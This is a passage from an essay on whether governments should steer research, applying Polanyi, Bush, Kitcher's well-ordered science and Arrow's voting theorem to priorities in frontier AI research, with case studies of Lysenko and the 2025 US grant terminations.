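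The planners' second difficulty is that they cannot foresee what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi rightly infers that Einstein could not have chosen his problem with such a use in mind. But the example is awkward for him because it shows that officials could plan an application of the theory, even though they could not have planned the theory itself in 1900. A large, secret and centrally directed programme was building the bomb while he spoke.

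Polanyi also offers evidence from an experiment in mild planning. In 1945 the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the Society recommended seven new schools of research, including one for analytic chemistry, but nobody mentioned this to Polanyi, who was Manchester's professor of physical chemistry. He treats the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on the choices scientists make for themselves. But the universities seem to have ignored the plan, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if they had followed it.

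Polanyi accepted ranking by scientific merit but rejected ranking by anything else. He wanted funders to move money from fields where the scientific yield was low to the "growing points", and he thought universities achieved this by hiring the most eminent candidate whatever the subject. Manchester's successive professors of physics, for example, had worked on spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. Scientific opinion would decide merit, though he admitted that it sometimes suppresses original work. The public would fund research without having a say in these decisions. In an earlier work that Fehér quotes, Polanyi wrote that science "governs itself under the goodwill of Society".

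"You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote, and he conceded that people might come to abhor a branch of research and stop it. If he is right, a government cannot order safe AI discoveries in advance, but it can close a dangerous field. His argument therefore counts more heavily against steering AI research than against banning it.

### Bush and the odds of discovery

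Vannevar Bush had better credentials as a planner than either of them, having run the American agency that organised civilian research during the Second World War. In July 1945 he told the President that many lessons from the wartime work would be useful in peacetime, but he urged caution in carrying over its methods and wanted its rigid controls removed. His report, *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the National Science Foundation; NSF, 2023), calls for public money to support scientists who work "on subjects of their own choice".

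Bush's reasoning is partly statistical. Some fraction of basic research is certain to produce something highly useful, but nobody can accurately predict the results of any one investigation. Suppose each of *n* independent projects has a probability *p* of leading to an important use. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a government funds 200 independent projects, each with a 2% chance of paying off, the chance that at least one will pay off is about 98%. An official can therefore be almost sure that the programme will pay off without knowing which project will do it. Funding only the projects with an obvious use would throw away many of those chances. Mills makes the historical version of this argument in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, tracing the atomic bomb, radar and the computer to theoretical work that mostly began outside any goal-directed programme.

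The arithmetic is consistent with favouring some areas over others. If *p* were 4% in one field and 1% in another, and officials could tell which was which, they should favour the first. Bush himself wanted extra public support for agriculture, housing, public health and military research. He also praised the government for coordinating the wartime development of penicillin without dictating how any laboratory should do its work. The stories told by defenders of basic research are mostly about successes, so they are of little use in estimating *p*.

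If valuable discoveries can come from anywhere, dangerous ones presumably can too, so a government that funds many undirected projects increases the chances of both. Unpredictability is a reason to fund research widely only if the unexpected discoveries do more good than harm, or if people can deal with the harmful ones afterwards.

Later writers also doubted Bush's sharp line between basic and applied work. In *Completing the Bush Model*, Stokes used the example of Louis Pasteur, who studied microbes both to understand them and to solve practical problems. The foreword to the NSF edition also acknowledges that the division is less clear than it was in 1945. Much AI research has both aims too, so a policy that protected only research "without thought of practical ends" would exclude most of it.

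### Freedom of research as a right

Freedom may lead to more discovery, as argued above, but it is also something that states owe to researchers under international law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, commits its parties in Article 15(3) to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". China is a party, but the United States, which signed the covenant in 1977, has never ratified it.

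The article does not define this freedom, but the UN committee that monitors the covenant interpreted it in General Comment No. 25 (2020). Under that interpretation, the freedom includes protection from undue influence on researchers' judgment, the possibility of setting up autonomous institutions that define their own aims and methods, and the right to withdraw from a project on grounds of conscience. This covers choice of topic to some extent, but it does not entitle anyone to a particular grant. Article 4 allows states to limit the covenant's rights by law, so long as the limits are compatible with the nature of the rights and serve only the general welfare in a democratic society. A government could therefore accept a right to research and still restrict a line of work.

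How much the right protects depends on why people should have it. Torsten Wilholt, a German philosopher of science, examined two main grounds for it in *Scientific Freedom: Its Grounds and Their Limitations* (2010). The epistemological argument, which is close to Polanyi's view, is that a community of researchers organises its search for knowledge more efficiently when they are free. The political argument is that citizens need scientific knowledge to form their opinions, so its production must be independent of those in power.

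The epistemological argument directly supports letting researchers choose their topics, because its claim is that they distribute themselves over problems better than a planner would. But if they crowd into a fashionable area and neglect a better one, the same reasoning supports a funder moving some of them. The argument also depends on the assumption that society wants more knowledge in the field, so it is a weak reply to someone who thinks a discovery would do more harm than good.

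The political argument mainly supports scientists' freedom to reach their own conclusions. If a ministry could dictate the results of studies on unemployment, voters would lose the means to judge the ministry. The argument also applies to the choice of topic when a government blocks a study because it fears the answer, since this keeps the finding out of public debate just as censoring it would. It is a much weaker reason to protect research with no bearing on public affairs, such as work on a faster method of training a model.

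A third argument is that respect for people requires leaving them free to think and to say what they think. This freedom covers a mathematician's choice of problem as well as her conclusions. But it does not entitle her to other people's money, and the argument weakens when an experiment puts others in danger. It therefore supports an AI researcher who needs a large cluster of chips less strongly than a philosopher who needs almost no equipment.

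### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

The standard example of political direction gone wrong is Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who became famous around 1929 for treating seed with cold so that farmers could sow winter wheat in spring. He rejected the idea of genes and held that plants pass on acquired traits. His promises suited a government that in 1931 demanded new crop varieties in about four years, when breeders usually needed ten or more. Stalin applauded him publicly in 1935, and in 1938 he became president of the national academy of agricultural sciences.

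Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had been the first president of that academy. The secret police arrested him in August 1940. The Royal Society elected him a foreign member in 1942, while he was in prison, and he died there in January 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. That approval settled the scientific question by decree. Universities dismissed geneticists, closed laboratories and withdrew textbooks. Lysenko kept much of his power until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and lost his institute the following year.

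Nobody seriously disputes that Lysenko wrecked Soviet genetics for a generation, but several larger claims are less certain. Popular accounts often mention 3,000 biologists who lost their posts or went to prison, a figure that groups together people who met very different fates. David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), found no simple match between a biologist's views on heredity and what happened to him in the terror of the 1930s. Polanyi wrote that the Soviets had stopped genetics for twenty-five years, but the outright ban dates from 1948, and some geneticists found shelter in physics institutes during the 1950s.

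The effect on harvests is also disputed. Some writers blame Lysenko for the famine of 1932–33, but he did not yet control Soviet agriculture, and forced collectivisation and grain seizures explain the famine much better. The Marxist biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin argued in *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985) that Soviet yields rose while he was dominant and that the statistics do not show the disaster people expect. Yields might have risen faster with good plant breeding, but nobody can measure that loss directly.

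According to Fehér, Polanyi was already using the Lysenko affair against the planners in 1942. Bernal damaged his own side by defending Lysenko after 1948. But the Soviet government did more than plan. It set a practical goal, which Bernal also favoured, then chose the winner of a factual dispute and punished the losers. Those last two steps caused most of the harm. In Aquinas's terms, the ruler had told the geometers what to conclude about the triangle. Still, the steps were connected, because officials who needed results in four years had a strong motive to believe Lysenko when he promised them.

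### The American grant terminations of 2025

In a milder and more recent case, US agencies ended research grants in 2025 because of their subject. In April the National Science Foundation announced that it was ending awards that did not match its priorities, including awards on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. By the middle of the year it had ended more than 1,500 grants, worth more than $1 billion in total. Education research lost the most, but the agency also ended grants for studies of how false claims spread online and of bias in AI systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, ended many more grants under a similar policy.

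The foundation gave two main reasons. It said its programmes to widen participation in science should be open to all Americans and not favour some groups at the expense of others. It also said it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' constitutional right to free speech. The White House extended the policy to AI standards in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's framework for managing AI risks.

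The courts gave researchers partial and uneven protection:

- In June 2025 Judge William Young in Boston ruled the NIH terminations illegal. In August the Supreme Court suspended the part of his ruling that restored the grants, worth about $783 million, because such claims probably belonged in a different court, the Court of Federal Claims. The vote was 5 to 4. A different majority of five left in place his decision against the guidance behind the terminations.
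- Also in June, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ordered several agencies, including the National Science Foundation, to restore grants to University of California researchers. She found that the government had probably discriminated against a viewpoint, in breach of the First Amendment. An appeals court refused in August to suspend her order.
- In August Judge John Cronan in New York declined to restore National Science Foundation grants at the request of sixteen states, partly because he too thought claims for the money belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

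A researcher's chances therefore depended on which court heard the case and who had sued, as well as on the merits of the decision. These orders also concerned grants that agencies had already awarded, which are easier to defend in court than a claim to a new grant. In 2026, Scientific American reported a plan to have political appointees choose among proposals in place of peer reviewers. That plan could have a larger effect on future research and leave judges less to reverse.

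The government has a better case than its critics sometimes allow. Every research budget favours some subjects, and Bush wanted his proposed agency to answer to the President and Congress. Voters had elected an administration that openly opposed these programmes, while Polanyi's system would have given them no say in the choice. Scientists could also lawfully continue the research if they found other funding.

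But the administration's opponents and supporters expected particular answers on these subjects. Ending a study of bias in hiring software prevents an unwelcome finding without anyone falsifying results, so here the political argument for scientific freedom does protect choice of topic. The terminations also wasted work, because a half-finished study may yield nothing. A government that wanted only to change its priorities could have let existing grants run out and awarded new ones differently.

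Like many arguments for limiting AI research, the free-speech reason for condemning a study depends on what other people might do with the results. Anyone who accepts such arguments needs a standard for how likely and how serious the misuse must be. Without one, officials can use these arguments against almost any research they dislike.

### Do Polanyi's premises hold for frontier AI?

Polanyi's argument depends on conditions that university science met fairly well in 1962. The companies that build frontier AI meet few of them.

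| Polanyi's condition | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Mature scientists choose their own problems | Managers assign staff and chips to projects |
| Everyone can see the latest results | Companies withhold many methods, failures and training details |
| Scientists judge merit by professional standards | Companies also judge it by products, rivals and investors |
| Reviewers in overlapping fields check each other | Outsiders often cannot repeat the work |

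Publication is the most important of these conditions, because mutual adjustment works only if people can see what others have done. Frontier AI has advanced very quickly even though most developers keep their training code secret, which by Polanyi's test should make progress slow. The companies are probably less isolated than their secrecy suggests, since staff change employers, rivals study each other's released systems, and universities publish freely. In a company with thousands of employees, researchers can also adjust to one another's work internally. Even so, the speed of the field is some evidence that directed teams can do well when they share a clear goal and have enough money.

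Polanyi might reply that he never meant his argument to cover such work. He excluded research in industrial and government laboratories, and he thought technology progressed differently from pure science. In an example that Fehér quotes, the candle, the gas burner and the electric lamp share no important principle, and each replaced the one before because it gave better or cheaper light. On her reading, he thought social direction did no harm in applied science and might even be necessary. Training a larger model to sell a better service looks much more like this kind of technological progress than like pure science. Polanyi's argument more plausibly covers the theory of why trained models work as they do, and much university research on interpretability.

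Bush had little faith in industry as a place for free inquiry either, because he thought preconceived goals and "the constant pressure of commercial necessity" generally inhibited it. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, concludes that Polanyi's warnings also apply to economic influence on research, though he would moderate Polanyi's main conclusions. A company that invokes scientific freedom against regulators is therefore using an argument meant for people in a different position, since its own researchers may have no more choice of topic than civil servants do.

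The companies could also draw on Polanyi's view of the market as a special case of mutual adjustment, in which prices guide firms as published results guide scientists. On this view, several competing firms might find better lines of research than one ministry. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on market prices, which leave out harm to others. Competition may therefore lead every firm towards the same profitable and dangerous work.

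So Bernal seems closer to the truth about frontier AI than about the science of his own day, because somebody already directs most frontier AI research. A government that intervened would replace or constrain whoever directs it now. Whether that would help depends on whether the government or the current directors are more likely to serve the public.

### A captured government may be worse than a captured firm

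An authority is captured when it serves a party, a ruler or an industry while claiming to serve everyone. Lysenko's patrons said they wanted to feed people, and the American agencies said they were protecting equal treatment and free speech. These are all good aims. Agreeing that research should serve human welfare therefore does little to prevent abuse, because the people in charge decide what counts as welfare in each case.

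A captured government is more to be feared than a captured company, mainly because its power reaches further. A company can close its own fairness team, but it cannot stop rivals or universities from studying fairness. A geneticist dismissed in Moscow in 1948 had almost nowhere else to work, because the state controlled nearly every laboratory in the country. Competing institutions also expose mistakes. Biologists abroad kept studying genes, and their results eventually made Lysenko's position embarrassing. If every country had adopted his doctrine, the error might have lasted much longer.

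In other respects a government is easier to correct than a company. Judges can require it to explain its decisions, as they did in 2025, and voters can replace it. The First Amendment restrains the American government but not private employers, so a researcher whose company drops a project because the likely findings would upset investors usually has no legal claim. She can resign, but if her work needs thousands of chips, few other employers could let her continue it. The two kinds of capture can also combine, for example if a large company persuades a government to adopt safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Both would describe the rules as protecting the public.

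Polanyi thought it made no difference whether research money came from few sources or many, provided that each followed scientific opinion. The events of 2025 suggest that the number of sources matters most when one of them stops following it. A captured agency can do limited damage if it supplies a tenth of a field's money, because researchers may find support elsewhere, but one that issues the only licences can stop the whole field, including the studies that would show it was wrong. A government therefore needs better safeguards against capture the more power it seeks over research, and it needs the best safeguards if it seeks the power to ban.

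## Can a divided public agree on one end for research?

Even a government that no ruler or industry had captured would need to know what its citizens wanted from research before it could rank areas of research. Aristotle thought a good lawgiver already knew this, and Bernal thought scientists did. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, has tried to describe how people with different values could work it out together. He calls his ideal well-ordered science.

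### Well-ordered science

In *Organizing Inquiry* and the next chapter of his book *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher asks what collective good research should promote. He doubts that anyone can define what is good for people without asking what they want on reflection. He also rejects a simple majority vote on projects, which he calls "vulgar democracy", because voters who knew little science would neglect important questions and pour money into a few popular topics. His model is a family choosing how to spend a free evening. Its members explain what they would like and why, learn about the options, and drop any plan that one of them would hate.

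In a whole society, representatives of each viewpoint would take the family's place, in proportion to the number of people who hold it. They would follow six steps.

1. The representatives start with their own preferences, learn what each line of research could contribute to practical life or to understanding, and revise their preferences accordingly.
2. They explain these "tutored" preferences to one another. Each respects the others' wishes and wants a result that leaves nobody badly underrepresented.
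3. They draw up a list of outcomes they want from research, with a weight for each. If they cannot agree on one list, they vote among the lists that everyone accepts as fair. If no list is acceptable to everyone, they vote among all those that anyone accepts.
4. Disinterested experts estimate the chance that each project would produce the outcomes on the list.
5. A disinterested arbitrator works out the best way to divide each possible total budget, leaving out research that would violate rights the representatives have agreed to protect.
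6. The representatives choose a budget and an agenda, by majority vote if necessary.

Science is well-ordered, for Kitcher, when actual research matches what the representatives he imagines would choose. They would deliberate again once the results came in to decide how to apply them. He thinks a real discussion on this scale would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", since real people are less patient and less well informed than his representatives.

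The fifth step is a calculation of expected value. If a division of the budget *a* gives outcome *i* the probability *pᵢ*(*a*), and the representatives gave that outcome the weight *uᵢ*, the arbitrator looks for the division with the largest total

Σ *pᵢ*(*a*) *uᵢ*.

Suppose the public gives a weight of 100 to preventing a large AI disaster and 5 to a better tool for reading X-rays. Experts think that spending $10 million would have a 2% chance of preventing the disaster or a 30% chance of producing the tool. The expected values are 2 and 1.5, so the money goes to disaster prevention. If the experts had said 1% instead of 2%, it would have gone to the X-ray tool, even though nobody's values had changed.

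Experts on AI disagree by much more than that. When experts disagree, Kitcher's arbitrator follows the majority view among the people whom well-informed representatives most often regard as experts. The arbitrator would also disqualify anyone with a personal stake in a project, which in frontier AI would exclude many of the people who know most about it. Kitcher responds by imagining experts with the same knowledge and no stake, but a real funding agency cannot consult them.

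Kitcher also changed his mind about whose views count. In 2001 the representatives spoke only for citizens of the country paying for the research, though they had to learn what people elsewhere needed. Ten years later he wanted a conversation "embodying all human points of view" (quoted in Jung, Kaiser and Seide, *Well-Ordered Philosophy*, 2013). The later version suits frontier AI better, because the harm from an accident or a new weapon would not be confined to one country. But his reason for the narrower group still has some force. He thought people who shared neither democratic ideals nor common projects would have little chance of reaching an understanding.

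### Why should an imaginary vote count?

Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, asks why anyone should judge research by a vote that never takes place. Kitcher's reason in 2001 was that people in democratic societies already accept democratic ideals. Keren replies that they also value truth, yet Kitcher denies that the pursuit of truth alone can set the goals of science, so people can likewise value democracy without wanting it to settle every question.

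In Keren's view, the usual arguments for democracy do not justify following an imagined vote. If officials could get the benefits of democracy by imagining votes, that would be an argument for abolishing elections. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in politics improved people's characters, but a debate that did not happen cannot do that. Other writers argue that voters together tend to choose good policies. An imaginary electorate might choose even better ones, but we are bad at predicting what it would choose.

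Keren finds arguments from equality more promising but rejects them too. Equal rights normally include a right to property, so people may, within limits, spend their own money on research that a majority would not choose. The answers to some questions have no practical use and matter most to the scientists who spend their lives on them. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might therefore give those scientists a larger say. Anyone who thinks equality requires a particular distribution of benefits has no reason to expect a vote to produce it.

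Kitcher's second book on the subject, *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), gave the ideal a different basis. According to Brown's review of the same title, Kitcher now held that people should accept an ethical conclusion if and only if an ideal conversation among all humans, present and future, would endorse it. Keren answers that such a conversation might endorse utilitarianism, which might in turn require letting scientists decide. Brown also sees a tension between the book and the views of John Dewey, the philosopher Kitcher claims to follow. Kitcher seems willing to let an elite run science if it comes close to the ideal result, whereas Dewey would have preferred real public participation even if the result was worse.

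Keren's arguments are persuasive for pure mathematics but weaker for frontier AI. A company's property rights do not include a right to endanger strangers, and if the research is dangerous, people outside the company also have a great deal at stake. Everyone then has a claim to some say, though not necessarily an equal say in every project. Keren would still keep Kitcher's deliberation as a check on our own views. If well-informed people who cared about each other would reject our priorities, we may have overlooked somebody's interests.

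### Verdicts that nobody can know

The check works only if we can tell what those people would say. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that we cannot. He compares Kitcher with the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls simplified the problem as far as he could by giving his choosers no conflicting preferences and a short list of principles, yet philosophers still dispute what they would pick. The choice of Kitcher's representatives is harder to predict, because they bring every human viewpoint and must divide a budget among all possible projects.

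In *Reply to Helen Longino*, Kitcher (2002) had already answered critics who found the ideal impractical. He said that they confuse an ideal with a procedure for reaching it, and that finding such a procedure would need a great deal of social science. In 2011 he added that an ideal is useful if we can see some first steps towards it, and that his own already settles a few clear cases. His main example is medicine, where critics of research funding complain that only 10% of the money goes to the diseases that cause 90% of the world's burden of illness. He thinks his representatives would adopt the fair-share principle, which Reiss and Kitcher (2009) define as matching each disease's share of research resources to its share of human suffering.

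Larroulet Philippi does not think the example succeeds. The same representatives might give priority to diseases of the worst-off people, or spend equally on two diseases even though one was much harder to cure. Kitcher's description does not determine which principle they would choose. Medicine, education and cosmology also have no obvious common measure. Convening a real panel of citizens could not settle the question either, because its members would not understand every field or be devoted to each other's wishes.

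Dale Jamieson made a related complaint in *Science's Social Responsibility* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). He suspects that Kitcher has confused what the representatives would decide with what Kitcher would like them to decide. They might well approve a policy that greatly benefited almost everyone but made the very poorest slightly worse off. Magnus (2008) similarly concludes in *Regarding scientific significance* that ideal deliberation would not produce a precise agenda for basic research, because the value of that research depends partly on what people happen to be curious about.

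These objections seem to rule out using the ideal to write a budget. A ministry could not use it to decide whether interpretability should get 12% or 20% of a safety programme's budget. The ideal is more useful for finding faults in how people currently make decisions. Kitcher describes several, including that early neglect of a group can perpetuate itself. Suppose most women had wanted a contraceptive pill for men, but researchers developed one for women first. The women's pill would then be cheaper and safer than any new pill for men, so women might go on choosing it and never get the option they originally wanted.

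Another fault is winning public money with misleading reasons. Scientists defended the Human Genome Project to Congress with talk of medical breakthroughs, although many of them mainly valued it for what it would reveal about biology. Its first practical result was bound to be genetic tests, often for conditions doctors could not treat. Kitcher thinks the project may have deserved its money anyway. But the promise of cures pressured researchers to produce quick results and distracted attention from the problems the tests would cause. A government that promised cures for cancer to justify funding larger AI models would run the same risk.

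### Research that companies pay for

Kitcher's scheme divides a common budget, but most frontier AI research is privately funded. The philosopher Helen Longino asked how private research could fit into well-ordered science. Kitcher replied that anyone committed to that ideal should "strenuously" resist the privatisation of research, because markets respond to the uninformed wishes of the rich and powerful. As an example, he said that more was invested in halting hair loss than in finding a vaccine for tuberculosis.

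Kitcher's standard shows what is wrong with commercial research but not what to do about it. By that standard, frontier AI was badly ordered from the start, and a government with a small share of the spending cannot reorder it through grants. It would have to regulate the companies, tax them to pay for neglected research, or buy that research from them. Jamieson had also said that we needed to know how Kitcher's ideal would work with private sponsors, patents and multinational companies. Kitcher's short reply to Longino does not discuss any of these issues.

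### When majorities go round in a circle

Kitcher falls back on a majority vote when his representatives cannot agree. But a vote can fail to produce a ranking even if all the voters are well informed and know exactly what they want. Suppose three groups of equal size have each ranked three areas of research.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Medical AI | Alignment | Bias research |
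| Engineers | Alignment | Bias research | Medical AI |
| Job applicants | Bias research | Medical AI | Alignment |

Patients and job applicants prefer medical AI to alignment, a majority of two to one. Patients and engineers prefer alignment to bias research. But engineers and job applicants prefer bias research to medical AI. Whichever area the government puts first, two-thirds of the public would prefer the same alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

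The chair of the meeting can exploit the circle by choosing the order of the votes. If the groups first vote between medical AI and alignment, medical AI wins and then loses to bias research. If they first vote between alignment and bias research, alignment wins and then loses to medical AI. The area that enters last always wins, so a captured agency could get the result it wanted from an honest vote.

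The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Take any finite group of at least two voters and at least three options. Arrow looked for a rule that would turn the voters' rankings into one consistent collective ranking and meet four conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
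- If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*.
- The collective order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each voter orders *x* and *y*, and not on opinions about a third option.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

No rule can meet all four. Majority voting breaks the first, because in the example above it gives no consistent ranking at all. Awarding points for each place breaks the third, since a voter's opinion of bias research can then change the order of medical AI and alignment. (It does not help here anyway. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, each area gets three points.)

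Arrow's result allows for common interests and for votes that are not arbitrary. If all rankings were equally likely, three voters choosing among three options would produce a cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, only about 6% of the time. A very large electorate would do so about 9% of the time. The risk grows with the number of options. With ten areas of research, almost half the time no area would beat every other in head-to-head votes of a large electorate. Real preferences are more alike than random ones, so these figures probably overstate the risk.

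The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings and ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose each group could score the areas out of ten on a common scale. Patients give medical AI 10, alignment 9 and bias research 0. Engineers give alignment 10, bias research 2 and medical AI 0. Job applicants give bias research 10, medical AI 3 and alignment 0. Alignment wins with 19 points, against 13 for medical AI and 12 for bias research. Kitcher's representatives record how much they want each outcome, but real voters can exaggerate, and it is unclear what would make one person's 9 equal to another's. Kitcher admits in a footnote that his procedure is open to problems of this kind, and hopes they arise only in far-fetched cases.

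Discussion may make circles rarer. In the example, each area is some group's last choice. If job applicants came to see alignment as a reasonable compromise and put it second, it would be nobody's last choice and would beat each of the others by two to one. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean, 2013) tests for this effect in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens discusses an issue with briefing materials and experts. Participants' rankings moved closer to a pattern that rules out circles, especially on less familiar issues. They only needed to agree on what the choice was about, not on which option was best.

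A government could also split the money instead of choosing one area, but votes on shares can cycle too. If each group cares only about its favourite area, an equal three-way split loses to a plan that gives half each to medical AI and alignment. That plan loses to one that gives medical AI 60% and bias research 40%, and so on. An equal split may still be fair, but people have to accept it for that reason, since it can't beat every rival in a vote.

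### Present harms and future catastrophes

AI researchers disagree over whether to concentrate on harms that AI already causes or on catastrophes it might cause later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who study the social effects of language models, replied within days. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, and the concentration of power in a few companies. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

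People who favour work on present harms can point to victims and measurements. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Researchers can check whether a fix to such a system has worked, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that has not happened. Critics also suspect that talk of superhuman machines flatters the companies and gives them an excuse not to deal with complaints about their current products.

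The case for working on future catastrophes rests on their size and on how long research takes. Society can fix a biased hiring system and compensate its victims, but nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. If a solution needs ten years of research, waiting for clear evidence of danger could leave too little time. This argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much research done now would reduce that likelihood. Someone who thought either was close to zero could reasonably prefer bias research without caring any less about human survival.

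The labels "near-term" and "long-term" hide some of this disagreement. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) separates four questions that people often treat as one: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon the effects come, how certain they are, and how extreme. A researcher may worry about an extreme harm from existing systems, or about a modest but lasting effect on democracy. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within a few years, so "long-term" describes their concern poorly.

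In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, in which some people read headlines about catastrophic risk. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which most participants found more concerning throughout. The experiments are good evidence about the public's worries, but they provide little evidence about grant money or ministers' time, which one cause can take from another.

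### Agreement on what to avoid

People who want different things may still want to avoid the same disasters, as Hobbes thought about war. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), known as ARCHES, Andrew Critch and David Krueger chose human extinction as the outcome that research should help to prevent, partly for what they called its "agreeability". Catholics, utilitarians and libertarians disagree about the good life, but very few of them want humanity to die out.

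People who agree on an end for research can still have very different priorities. All three groups in the voting example could accept that extinction would be the worst possible outcome, yet the job applicants might still rank alignment last because they thought extinction very unlikely or alignment research useless. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and the rest gave lower figures.

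A list of harms to avoid does not automatically favour alignment research over bias research, because discrimination is also a harm. Most people would give up something to reduce the risk of extinction, but they disagree about how much. Agreement on avoiding catastrophe can justify some spending on prevention, and perhaps a ban on an experiment that most informed people consider reckless, but it cannot rank the rest of the field.

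### The same policy for different reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed that judges often agree on a decision without agreeing on a theory of why it is right. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that this is a good way for divided societies to make decisions, since people can live together without settling their deepest disputes. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls hoped for a more ambitious "overlapping consensus", in which citizens with different religions and philosophies accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Unlike Sunstein's agreements, which are mostly about particular cases, this consensus covers the principles of a whole political system and has to survive changes in who holds power.

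People can probably agree on which research to fund without agreeing on why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes such agreements, which it calls incompletely theorised, between people concerned with near-term and with long-term risks from AI. Model evaluation is a plausible subject for an agreement of this kind. Patients want to know whether a diagnostic system makes dangerous mistakes, engineers want to know whether a model is deceiving its users, and job applicants want to know whether it treats them fairly. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of safety research priorities, likewise brought together researchers from rival countries.

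A shared second choice can break the circle in the voting example. Suppose all three groups rank evaluation research second, just below their favourite. Only patients would then prefer medical AI to it, only engineers would prefer alignment, and only job applicants would prefer bias research. Evaluation research would therefore beat each of the other areas by two to one, although no group ranks it first.

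The agreement may break down once the money arrives. If an agency can fund only one large evaluation, it must decide whether to test for errors in diagnosis, deception or discrimination, and the groups may disagree because they support evaluation for different reasons. A new discovery can also end the agreement. If researchers found a cheap way to remove bias from hiring systems, job applicants would lose their reason to support evaluation. These agreements therefore suit grants that come up for renewal every few years better than they suit permanent institutions.

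### Several funders with different ends

A society could also do without a single end. A health ministry, an AI safety institute and a civil rights foundation could each support the research it cares about without having to win a vote. Pierson and Millum take a similar approach to medicine in *Health Research Priority Setting*, asking what governments, international bodies, charities and companies each owe to the people their research might benefit. A funder can therefore have duties of its own without following a common agenda.

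With many funders, however, how much each end counts depends on how much money its supporters have. People with no rich patron and no influence over a ministry may get nothing, the neglect Kitcher complained about. The arrangement works tolerably well when a bad decision can at worst waste money, but badly for dangerous research, because a project needs only one willing funder. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. If ten funders independently judge a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Separate funders can pursue different benefits, but they need some common rules about serious harm to outsiders.

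### Citizens' panels and opinion surveys

Real deliberation about research is rare, but Britain has tried it. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, held public workshops on six possible medical uses of nanotechnology before inviting proposals. The physicist Richard Jones, who advised the council, described the exercise in *When It Pays to Ask the Public* (2008). Participants were keen on preventing disease and detecting it early, and less enthusiastic about devices that would both diagnose and treat a patient. The council considered their views when it wrote its call for proposals. The organisers had already chosen nanotechnology and the six uses, so the public had a say in priorities within a field but not between fields.

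Juries have also considered a trade-off that matters for interpretability research. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two juries of 18 people each, in Manchester and Coventry, which met for five days. They compared systems that were more accurate with systems that could better explain their decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, jurors generally preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important. A general survey that asked people to choose between accuracy and explainability would have missed this difference.

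Larger panels tend to avoid such choices. During its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people over three weekends to discuss AI. They produced joint recommendations for the EU but did not have to divide a research budget, which is harder than agreeing on a list of good aims because it means deciding which aims should get less money.

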